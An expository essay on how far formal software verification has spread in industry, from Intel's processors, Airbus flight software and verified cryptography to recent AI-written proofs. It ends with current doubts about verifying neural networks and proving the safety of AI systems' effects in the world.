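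General software remained difficult too. Interviewed by Communications of the ACM after they won the 2007 Turing Award, Sifakis put the limit at perhaps 10,000 lines, and Clarke said that combining model checking with other automatic analysis could find errors in software but not prove it correct. Formal proof can avoid the explosion because one argument can cover every value of a variable. For example, each of Anthropic and Theorem's no-crash proofs covers so many inputs that the count has more than 150 million digits.

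## How far industry adopted verification, and the optimists' failed forecasts

Since the 1990s, companies have used formal verification to prove properties of processors, drivers, aircraft, trains and cloud services, mostly where an error would have been expensive for the company itself and not only for its customers. Hardly anyone has tried to verify most other software. Early supporters of verification expected it to spread further, and some of their forecasts were as wrong as the critics'.

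### Intel after the division fault

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that his computer's new Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. In the best-known example, the Pentium gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which is about 1.33382. The processor worked out a quotient a few binary digits at a time and looked up each step in a table on the chip. According to *Computer-aided verification*, Intel explained that its designers had put the table into the hardware with a faulty script, which left out a few essential values. The table's design was probably correct, so a proof about the design alone would have missed the fault. Some put the cost to Intel at $500 million.

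Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, write that verifying arithmetic circuits has been a focus at the company ever since. The title of Limor Fix's history, *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel* (2008), suggests that Intel had begun using formal verification before then. But its first concerted effort on floating-point arithmetic, for the Pentium Pro, was essentially a one-off research project. With the Pentium 4, the work moved into the team developing the product.

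In the most ambitious project, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues verified the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out calculations, as they described in 2009 in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. That part handles more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the processor breaks each program instruction.

They used symbolic simulation, which sets a circuit's inputs to variables instead of 0s and 1s. If the inputs of an AND gate are a and b, its output is the formula "a and b". The formulas at the end of the run cover every combination of inputs at once. A single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, about 10^48, which is too many to test one by one.

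The formulas were binary decision diagrams, which grow exponentially for multiplication, so the engineers split the multiplication proofs into steps. They had to write an invariant for the control logic by hand. It had about 800 parts, many needed only because the chip saves power by stopping the clocks of idle circuits.

The project took about 20 person-years, roughly what testing would have taken and "perhaps slightly on the high side". It replaced coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs until they have hit nearly all of them. The engineers kept some simpler tests and still simulated the whole processor. The simulation ran at two or three clock cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished chip, so all the simulated cycles from a large server farm added up to no more than a few minutes of real use.

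Three bugs in the execution engine reached the first chips, fewer than in any other major part of the processor. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to proofs they had not yet finished.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why other teams had found it hard to justify verification. If a company tests thoroughly first, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. A small verification effort afterwards finds nothing, and a thorough one finds only a few rare errors. Combining the two methods on one component also saves little, because engineers rely on random tests to find problems nobody thought of, and those tests still have to cover the whole component. Intel saved money on testing only by dropping most of it, a risk a manager is unlikely to take without years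 of experience. Intel had that experience, along with reusable proofs from three earlier processors.

*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) calls comprehensive verification of execution engines standard in virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades. Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022) report in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* that symbolic simulation was still the main method. Intel also runs every design through equivalence checking, which proves that the detailed circuit computes the same thing as the description it came from. Design engineers run this check without help from specialists.

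Formal property verification, which proves that a circuit has the properties its designers want, spread more slowly. In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues (2022) list the method's advantages for Intel's graphics chips and ask why so few engineers had adopted it.

### Drivers, flight controls and a driverless metro

Around 2000, device drivers caused most Windows crashes. Other companies had written many of the drivers, but customers blamed Microsoft. This gave Microsoft a reason to pay for SLAM, its model checker for drivers. SLAM checks that a driver follows the operating system's rules, such as not releasing a lock it does not hold. Tests can easily miss a violation that happens only when a rare operation fails halfway through. Microsoft included the checker in its kit for driver developers as Static Driver Verifier, which supplemented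 testing rather than replacing it.

Airbus had to satisfy regulators, and a software failure could crash its fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer turns the pilot's movements into movements of the control surfaces. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and his colleagues had developed in Paris, proved automatically that the A340's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Analysing the program's 132,000 lines of C took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary PC. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380.

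Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with simpler descriptions such as ranges. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 11, so a program can safely divide by x + 1. But ranges can lose information. If an analyser calculates x − x from the two ranges alone, it gets anything from −10 to 10, although the answer is always 0. It would then falsely warn that x − x + 1 might be zero. Astrée's developers added more precise descriptions until there were no false alarms left on the Airbus program. They could do this because flight-control programs are unusually regular, and the same analyser would have failed on a typical web browser.

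For parts of the A380's software, Airbus replaced unit tests, which try out each routine separately, with proofs that the routines met their specifications. Certification rules made those tests expensive, so a proof that regulators accepted in their place could pay for itself.

Paris Metro line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport developed the line's safety software with the B method, in which engineers prove each step of refinement from specification to code. They wrote about 115,000 lines in B's own language, from which a tool generated 86,000 lines of Ada. This work produced 27,800 statements to prove, and software proved almost 92% of them automatically. People proved the remaining 2,250 or so with a proof tool in about seven person-months. Matra dropped unit testing for this software and reported that neither later tests nor passenger service had revealed any errors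 in it.

Line 14 casts doubt on De Millo and Lipton's 2010 claim that there were still no "human-written proofs of real systems". By then it had been carrying passengers for more than a decade, using a verified program ten times as long as seL4. They could answer that software wrote most of the proofs. The seven person-months do not include writing the 115,000 lines of B, which was most of the work, but Matra would have needed some design documents even without verification.

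### Cryptography and cloud services

Cryptographic code is better suited to verification than most software because its specification is usually a few lines of published mathematics. It also has bugs that tests can miss. Curve25519, a common method for two computers to agree on a secret key, calculates with 255-bit numbers. A processor handles 64 bits at a time, so the code splits each number into pieces and carries digits from one piece to the next. A mistake in a carry might affect only one input in 2^64. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker could construct such an input.

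In November 2017 Mozilla added a verified version of Curve25519 to Firefox. The code came from HACL*, a library by researchers at Inria in France, Microsoft and elsewhere. They had proved that it computes the right result, never misuses memory, and never branches on a secret, since the running time could then reveal it. Google added arithmetic from Fiat-Crypto, an MIT project with proofs in Coq, to the library that Chrome uses. The Linux kernel took code from both projects, and in 2025 Python's developers finished replacing its standard hash functions with about 15,000 lines of C from HACL*. In all these cases verified code replaced hand-written code that already worked. Companies could accept it because it was about as fast as the old code or faster, and because academic researchers had done the proofs.

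Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, first used formal methods to check designs rather than code. From 2011, its engineers described the protocols behind ten large systems in Lamport's specification language TLA+ and ran a model checker on them. In the database DynamoDB, they found a bug that took a sequence of at least 35 steps to appear and had survived design reviews, code reviews and tests.

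Later projects verified code. AWS's authorization engine decides whether to allow each user's request, and it handles a billion requests every second. Any change to it could lock out customers or let in intruders. Over four years, engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved that it met its specification and translated it into Java. They still had to check whether the specification matched what the old engine did, so they compared the two on 10^15 real requests. The new engine, deployed in 2024, was three times as fast. AWS also reported that optimised code for RSA signatures, which a proof made safe to deploy, ran between 33% and 94% faster on its own processors, depending on the length of the key.

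In 2025 Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai of AWS described these methods as part of a range that also includes simulation and testing, and wrote that proofs had let teams make optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. By October 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, was a vice president at AWS. He told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean already had two verified proof checkers, with a third on the way. None of Amazon's figures gives the share of its code that is verified.

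### How little software anyone had verified

Nobody has counted the world's verified software, so its share of all software is unknown. In 2009 Jim Woodcock and colleagues published a survey of 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods, but it doesn't show how many other projects had not used them.

Practitioners agree that industry used formal verification very little. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that it was still used mainly in research projects and was uncommon in industry, even for medical devices and aircraft. Slides from a talk for BCS, the British professional society for computing, describe formal methods as still little used outside safety and security.

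Kleppmann guessed that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. At the seL4 team's pace of about 435 lines of C per person-year, 500 people working by hand would verify around 220,000 lines a year. According to Hoare's *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), the telephone exchanges of the mid-1990s already ran tens of millions of lines. Ten million lines would have taken all 500 people about 46 years to verify, and the telephone companies were making thousands of updates a year.

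Cost was the most obvious reason for the low share. In *Software quality*, Cook (2018) considers the objection that a bug once crashed a $300 million space probe. He replies that spending another billion dollars on verification might have prevented the crash, but the same money could have sent three more probes. He argues that code reviews and tests achieve acceptable quality more cheaply for most software.

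This reasoning depends on who pays for the bugs. Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost, so a developer may sensibly decide against a proof that would be worth its price to society as a whole. The US Department of Commerce estimated in 2002 that avoidable software errors cost the American economy between $20 billion and $60 billion a year, with users paying over half. Intel, by contrast, had to pay for its own mistake and could not repair chips it had already sold.

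Proofs took even more work when requirements changed. Hoare repeated the usual complaint that customers don't know what they want and then constantly change their minds. A programmer can often update the code quickly, but the seL4 team found that repairing the proof can take far longer.

The third reason was that people can live with most bugs. Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Programmers find and fix the vicious kind during testing and early use, because most people use a program in the same few ways. After that, a newly found error may be so rare that nobody would expect to meet it again for 5,000 years. If users report 100 such errors a year, the program must contain about 100 × 5,000, or half a million. Fixing every reported error would remove only 20% of the total in 1,000 years, and some of the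 fixes would introduce new errors. Hoare concluded that beyond a certain point both supplier and customer are better off leaving such errors alone.

But his calculation assumes that users come across errors by accident. An attacker searches for errors that rarely affect ordinary users and triggers them deliberately. In his 2009 retrospective, Hoare wrote that hackers had finally interested the software industry in verification, and that this was "totally unpredicted and unpredictable". He and others had expected a fatal accident to do it, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, but this never happened. When a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers responded with more testing, which was reasonable, since a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error. The Pentium fault did move Intel towards proof, but that fault was in hardware and cost the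 company a lot of money.

### Forecasts that proof would replace debugging

In the early 1960s John McCarthy wrote that instead of debugging a program, people should prove that it meets its specification and have a computer check the proof. He set no date for this. Edsger Dijkstra went further in his 1972 Turing Award lecture. He predicted that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would need only a few percent of the labour to build the kinds of systems that then strained their abilities, and that these systems would be "virtually free of bugs". He was relying on better ways of designing programs together with their proofs. His forecast was wrong about both the date and the labour required.

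Hoare was more careful about dates, but like many of his colleagues he thought that testing would become less effective as programs grew, and that large software would therefore be dangerously unreliable without proof. By 1996 he thought this was wrong. Telephone exchanges and aircraft worked even though they depended on millions of lines of code that nobody had proved correct. He cited an analysis by Donald MacKenzie of several thousand deaths connected with computers, which attributed only about ten to software errors.

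Hoare had admitted his own error in a different paper a year before his 1996 diagnosis. He recalled that ten years earlier, researchers in formal methods had predicted that programmers would gratefully welcome their help, and added that "I was the most mistaken among them". He now thought the world did not suffer much from the problem their research was meant to solve. In 2009 he called his view of testing the one thing he had got "spectacularly wrong". He said he had not realised that tests also weed out careless programmers, and that his basic mistake was "to set up proof in opposition to testing".

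He attributes the reliability of software mostly to ordinary engineering. Managers made designers defend their plans before experienced colleagues. Programmers surrounded their code with redundant checks, and telephone exchanges ran auditing programs that looked for implausible data and reset it to safe values. These audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months, but occasionally caused a call to be lost.

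But Hoare also thought that programmers owed more to the theory of proof than they realised. They were once proud of their skill with jumps, instructions that send the machine to any other point in the program. IBM wanted them to replace jumps with a few regular structures, such as loops, which make programs much easier to reason about. Managers needed to know that this was always possible, and they learned from a theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini that it was.

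Hoare's best example is type checking. A programmer declares that a variable holds a whole number, and the compiler checks that no operation in the program can store text in it. This is a proof about every possible run, and millions of programmers get it automatically many times a day. If it counts as formal verification, the optimists' tool has spread to a large share of the world's software, but only with a very weak specification, since a program can pass the type checker and still calculate salaries incorrectly.

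### The verifying compiler and its deadlines

In 2003, seven years after explaining why software did not need proof, Hoare proposed a worldwide effort to automate it. A verifying compiler would check a program against its specification before the program ran, much as compilers already checked types. In *The Verifying Compiler*, he listed the idea among possible grand challenges for computer science, with the remark "abandoned in 1970s". He argued that solvers, model checkers and faster machines had since removed most of the obstacles, and that viruses had given people a reason to care.

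Unlike most forecasts in this debate, the proposal included a test of success. The project would succeed if the compiler became a standard part of a widely used programming toolset, and if researchers had used it to check basic properties of millions of lines of open-source software and to verify critical parts more fully. This might take a thousand person-years and "ten years or more". In the longer term, Hoare looked forward to commercial software with an 80% chance of needing no correction in its first ten years.

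In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, Hoare (2005) hoped to have an automatic program verifier within fifty years of James King's 1969 doctoral thesis, which had proposed one. "We only have fifteen years left to do it," he wrote. In July 2005, Hoare and Misra set a target of a million lines of verified code in *Verified software*. The published version, *Verified Software* (2008), set out a plan for hundreds of programs of up to 100,000 lines each, as a realistic sample of what people use computers for. In 2007, Hoare, Misra and colleagues restated the goals for the following fifteen years in *The Verified Software Initiative*.

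| Proposed in | Goal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A verifying compiler as a standard tool, tried on millions of lines of open-source code | 2013 at the earliest |
| 2005 | An automatic verifying compiler | 2019 or 2020 |
| 2005 | More than a million lines of verified code, from a wide range of applications | 2025 |
| 2007 | A complete theory of programming and tools that scale to industrial software | 2022 |

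Researchers missed these deadlines, though they produced much of what the plan called for, including Dafny and the proofs of seL4 and CompCert. In September 2022, Shankar's *The Verified Software Programme* still described the programme as laying foundations. He and Peter Müller had titled their 2021 review *The First Fifteen Years of the Verified Software Project*, which suggests that they expected the work to continue. No verifying compiler had become a standard tool for ordinary programmers, and most commercial software still needs corrections within weeks of its release.

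The target of a million verified lines may be close, depending on how one counts. The lowest levels of verification that Hoare and Misra accepted were freedom from specific faults, such as buffer overflows, and general "crash-proofing", which is roughly what Anthropic and Theorem's no-crash proofs of October 2026 established. Those proofs run to 180 million lines, at about 33 lines per machine instruction in the one program with published figures. If that ratio is typical, they cover around 5.5 million instructions, which would be some 900,000 lines of C at six instructions per line. The number of distinct lines is smaller, because test programs for the same library share much of their code. Still, a few people with an AI model came close to a target that Hoare and Misra had expected to take over a thousand person-years, though they did so a year after the last deadline and by a method that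 was not in the plan.

Hoare also misjudged which of two problems was harder. In his 2003 list of challenges, he marked a program that plays the board game Go at a professional standard as "too difficult". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, when ordinary programmers still had no verifying compiler.

### Whether AI has made verification mainstream

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that verification was likely to become mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He argued that language models would make proofs much cheaper and that developers would want more of them, because a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. He thought full automation was easy to imagine "in the next few years". He expected the main obstacle would soon be culture, since people would first have to notice that the method had become practical.

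Eleven months later, Keles wrote that AI "*has* made formal verification go mainstream". He cited the rapid growth in the number of verification start-ups, prominent developers' discussion of the subject, and projects including Google DeepMind's work on the messaging service Signal and the company Harmonic's verification of C programs and hardware designs. He also guessed that AI had multiplied the world's software by ten and the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand.

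If both guesses are right, the verified share has grown a hundredfold, from one line in a million to still only one line in ten thousand. Start-ups and public enthusiasm are good evidence that people are interested and that investors expect customers, but they don't measure use. Measuring use would require knowing how many companies routinely run proofs during development, or how much of the code they ship has a proof, and neither author gives those figures.

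Kleppmann's premise about cost has held up well for no-crash proofs and for known theorems in mathematics. His forecast that verification will become mainstream can't be judged yet, because it has no date and no definition of "mainstream". Keles claims that verification is already mainstream. He is probably right if that means it gets a lot of attention, but the claim has no support so far if it means that a large share of software is verified.

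Keles is wary of what the growth means. People used to assume that a "formally verified" system had an interesting specification, because a researcher's reputation depended on it and other experts had reviewed the work. Now that proofs are so plentiful, he wants to abolish the phrase and have people name the properties they have proved. He also expects a limit to how far verification can spread. Car engines and databases have precise jobs, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat or a good user interface. If he is right, much of the software closest to users will stay unverified, except for narrow properties such as never crashing, even if proofs become easy to produce.

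### Size, effort, strength and share

Verification has clearly scaled in program size. In the 1970s researchers could verify programs that fit on a page. By 2003 industry had proofs about programs of around 100,000 lines. The metro's engineers and Astrée's developers achieved this without AI.

The effort needed to verify each line of code fell early for a few kinds of program, where a tool could do most of the proving. The strongest proofs about ordinary C code still took person-years for every few hundred lines until language models arrived. Effort has fallen steeply since then, but the drop is recent, and some of the evidence for it comes from companies' own estimates.

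Verification has scaled least in the strength of the properties proved. Full specifications are still mostly limited to arithmetic circuits, cryptography, compilers, small kernels and a few safety systems. Beyond these, the largest proofs cover weak properties, such as the absence of crashes.

Verified software made up a negligible fraction of all code in 2025, and nobody has shown that this has changed, but its share of use is much larger. Billions of people rely on verified arithmetic every time a browser opens a secure connection, and on verified circuits whenever an Intel processor adds two numbers. Companies chose to verify small components that run constantly, where one proof covers an enormous number of calculations. The optimists had expected proof to become part of every programmer's work, but apart from type checking, it hasn't.

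## Present doubts about verifying AI systems

Language models can now write proofs about ordinary programs, but that does not settle whether anyone can verify the models themselves. "Verifying AI" can mean proving something about a trained network, about the ordinary code around it, or about what the whole system does in the world. A good reason to doubt that one of these is possible may not apply to the others.

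### The network, the code and the world

A delivery drone with a camera might fly over a town full of people, dogs and washing lines, using a trained neural network to classify whether each picture shows a person. The network's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, not from code that someone wrote. Ordinary software uses the network's output to control the motors.

| Target | What a proof might state | What the proof takes for granted |
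|---|---|---|
| The trained network | The network outputs "person" for this picture and for every picture that differs from it only slightly | The picture really shows a person |
| The ordinary code | Whenever the network outputs "person", the software stops the descent | The network's output is right |
| Effects in the world | The chance that a flight injures someone is below one in a billion | A model of the drone, the weather and the people below, and a definition of injury |

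Proving properties of an AI system's code is ordinary program verification. The main present doubts are about verifying neural networks and the system's effects in the world.

### What verifiers can prove about networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fitted numbers, called parameters, and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

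Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. They take one picture, let the brightness of every pixel change by at most a small amount, and ask whether any such change can alter the network's answer. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are more than 10^1,465 variations, so nobody can test them all.

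Verifiers instead calculate with ranges, as Astrée does, and lose information in the same way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give an example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Adding these ranges gives a range of −4 to 4 for y₁ + y₂, but y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Better verifiers therefore keep formulas in terms of the original inputs, so x₂ cancels out.

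A ReLU complicates these formulas if its input could be negative or positive. The verifier encloses the result between two straight lines, which loses some precision. If the final bounds are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into a case where the input is negative and a case where it isn't, then recomputes the bounds for each. Enough splitting settles any question about a ReLU network, but splitting on k units can produce 2^k cases.

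Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. Thirteen tools competed on standard cloud computers, with a time limit for every problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by a proof or by finding a counterexample. Some of its results were:

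| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

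VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Its 18 problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were about 2,000 times smaller, but their problems were much harder to solve. This was partly because the problem-setters had removed the pictures that a simple method could verify. Transformers' outputs are also harder to bound, because transformers multiply varying quantities together.

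Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. This result calls for caution because the problem setters had also removed pictures with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that "proved" everything would have got full marks. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

Even the winner gave one such answer. Most of these tools do not produce a proof that a small kernel could check, so users must trust the whole verifier. Verifiers also tend to reason about exact numbers, while computers round, which can matter when a result is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

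Local robustness is also a weak property. A proof that the drone's network gives the same answer for a picture and all its near neighbours doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't cover the next picture the camera takes. Some problems in the competition involve stronger properties, such as the ACAS Xu requirement that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, for a whole range of distances and speeds. People can state this property because the network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning.

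### How far this is from a language model

For the sentence classifiers in the table, the proof covers only a small network that classifies lists of 30 numbers. A separate language model, which the proof does not cover, first turns each sentence into such a list. Some of these classifiers decide whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, which matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose this. The verifiers found counterexamples to 61% of the properties for these classifiers. Some counterexamples may be harmless, since a list of 30 numbers need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

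*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has about 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Its attention heads determine which earlier words it draws on at each point in a text. For each head, Ataei calculated a limit on how far the output can move when the inputs change slightly. His limits were tighter than those of standard methods on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

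GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Ataei bounded them one at a time. A guarantee about the model's text would have to combine the bounds for all the heads with those for the layers in between, and each step can widen the bounds. The largest current models are thousands of times bigger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that solvers and range-based methods work only on small networks so far, but predicts that people will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. It gives no date, and nobody has yet verified such a property for the behaviour of a whole model of that size.

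### Whether exact checking is intractable

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for every such network would also solve 3-SAT and thousands of other hard problems quickly. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. A simple version of the idea works like this:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
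2. For a condition such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", compute ReLU(b − a − c). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds.
3. For each variable x, compute x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between.
4. Add everything up to get the output.

The output can be 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Proving that the output is always positive is therefore the same as proving that the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

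NP-completeness, like Stockmeyer and Meyer's bound, concerns only the worst case. It therefore does not prove what sceptics infer from it, that exact checking must take exponential time and that nobody will ever check a network with billions of parameters exactly. The VNN-COMP organisers even included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled them all.

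The ACAS Xu networks show that worst-case complexity can be a poor guide to actual running time. When researchers first verified them, around the time of the NP-completeness proof, a single property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though on faster hardware. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of the problems.

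People can also train a network to be easy to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The best of one set of networks that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 85% of small pictures correctly, while ordinary networks manage over 95% on the same collection. Another, which classified 84% correctly, gave a provably correct and stable answer for 66% of the pictures when each brightness value could change by two steps out of 255. For changes of eight steps, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly and gave a provably correct and stable answer for 35%. The drone's owner might accept fewer right answers in exchange for a guarantee, but a company selling a chatbot probably would not.

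Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard verifiers keep everything on a single graphics processor, where one very wide layer can take up 4 gigabytes before verification starts. They spread the parameters over two processors and got exactly the same bounds with 34% to 39% less peak memory. They also found that once the verifier starts splitting cases, the adjustable lines that enclose each ReLU take up most of the memory, rather than the parameters.

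Ataei proved that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard, even with only two words, if the numbers that represent the word doing the attending can vary. If those numbers stay fixed, or if the substitute words come from a given list, the exact answer is easy to compute. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on which changes the proof has to cover, and a proof about swapping listed synonyms may be feasible when one about every small change is not.

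Some researchers settle for a weaker guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to set a rigorous upper limit on the probability that a model does something unsafe, rather than prove that it never will. The simplest such limit comes from sampling. If 30,000 random conversations contain no unsafe answer, the rate for conversations of that sort is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This method works for a model of any size, but the limit doesn't apply to attackers, who don't choose conversations at random.

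The doubt about exact checking holds today for language models but has turned out to be wrong for many image and control networks. Its premise about the worst case has been proved, but that proof doesn't determine the practical limit.

### Whether a network has parts that people can prove separately

The large proofs about ordinary software follow a structure that someone designed, such as CompCert's passes or seL4's functions and levels of description. Nobody divided a trained network into subroutines or wrote down what each part should do. A sceptic can therefore accept the existing proofs about programs and still argue that a proof about a network has to deal with the whole network at once.

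One reply is that training may produce structure that nobody designed, which people can find and use in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Jason Gross and colleagues, tested this in 2024. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's parameters, how it arrives at its answers.

Researchers trained very small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on every list proves exactly how often it is right. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but it is infeasible for a language model. GPT-2 can take 1,024 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,257, which gives about 10^4,814 possible inputs.

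Gross and colleagues explained that their network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can follow the same two steps. It first uses the parameters to show that a larger number always gets more attention than a smaller one, by at least a certain margin. It then shows that the network still gives the right answer even if the remaining attention goes to the most misleading numbers possible. The computation for such a proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, which reduces it by a factor of roughly 64 here and by far more for longer lists.

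They wrote 102 variants of such proofs and tried them on 151 networks, each trained from a different random start. Writing shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. But the parameters also contained small irregularities that no explanation covered. A short proof has to assume that these all push towards the wrong answer at once, and the assumed errors grow from one step to the next. The shortest proofs therefore guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks had.

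Later that year Wilson Wu, Gross and others applied the method to networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their proofs took 30% of the time needed to check every input. For 45% of the networks, the proofs guaranteed that at least 95% of the answers were right. Explanations that other researchers had published for the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee, so attempting a proof was also a good test of whether an explanation was complete.

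Another option is to discard the network once it has learned something. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool examined it and wrote a Python program to do the same thing. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. The proof covers only the Python program, so people would have to run it in place of the network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a related approach of matching transformers with weighted automata, which are machines that move between states, with a number attached to each move, and have a well-developed theory.

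These results refute the claim that no trained network has structure a proof can use. However, the networks were all tiny and had learned tasks with exact mathematical answers. Nobody has written a compact proof about a large language model. It is also unclear what such a proof would state, since "gives a helpful answer", unlike "outputs the largest number", is not a complete specification.

### Whether anyone can specify harm and model the world

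The boldest proposals concern AI's effects in the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They argued that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. Under their proposal, DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips that run AI would not operate without a proof of safety.

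*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more detailed version with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world and how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

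Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that such methods would not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. His argument has five premises:

1. People can prove things only about mathematical descriptions, so a guarantee about the world is at best a guarantee about a model of it.
2. The most serious threats act through human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model accurately enough.
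3. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the present state of the world, which nobody can collect.
4. AI will not remove these obstacles until it is already dangerous.
5. People would have to keep inspecting a physical machine to know that a proof is about that machine and not a different one.

The first premise is correct, and Smith and Fetzer made the same point in the 1980s. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers proved that part of its landing system's design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely on Mars.

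For the second and third premises, he considers a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024 a team at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain in the same detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection more colourfully, describing what is being asked for as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

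Omohundro answered that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have good models of bridges, circuits and chemical plants. This is a fair reply for bridges but doesn't help much with viruses, because knowing the laws a body obeys is very different from being able to calculate what the body will do.

His other, better reply was that people can design a machine whose safety is easy to prove instead of verifying whatever machine they already have. For example, a DNA synthesiser could make only sequences on an approved list, and someone could prove that its software never makes anything else. The proof would need no biology, but biologists would still have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine would reject many harmless requests. Someone might also order approved pieces and join them elsewhere.

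Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for an exact simulation either, only a cautious upper limit on the risk, which a model can give if its errors overstate the danger. This weakens Dickson's second premise, but a cautious model with very little information about viruses would have to reject almost everything. Nobody has shown that such a model can be both cautious and useful for a threat that acts through human biology. Misinformation is harder still, because a true statement can mislead people when presented out of context, and people disagree about what should count as misinformation.

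In his fourth premise, Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, and it has since become very good at that. He doubted that it would soon help with models of the world and with data, and there is still little evidence that he was wrong about either.

In their original paper, Tegmark and Omohundro answered the fifth premise by proposing hardware that will not run any program without a valid proof. People would then have to trust the hardware and its makers. Supporters of the approach still consider the matter unsolved. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists as an open problem how someone who receives a proof can know that it applies to the system in front of them.

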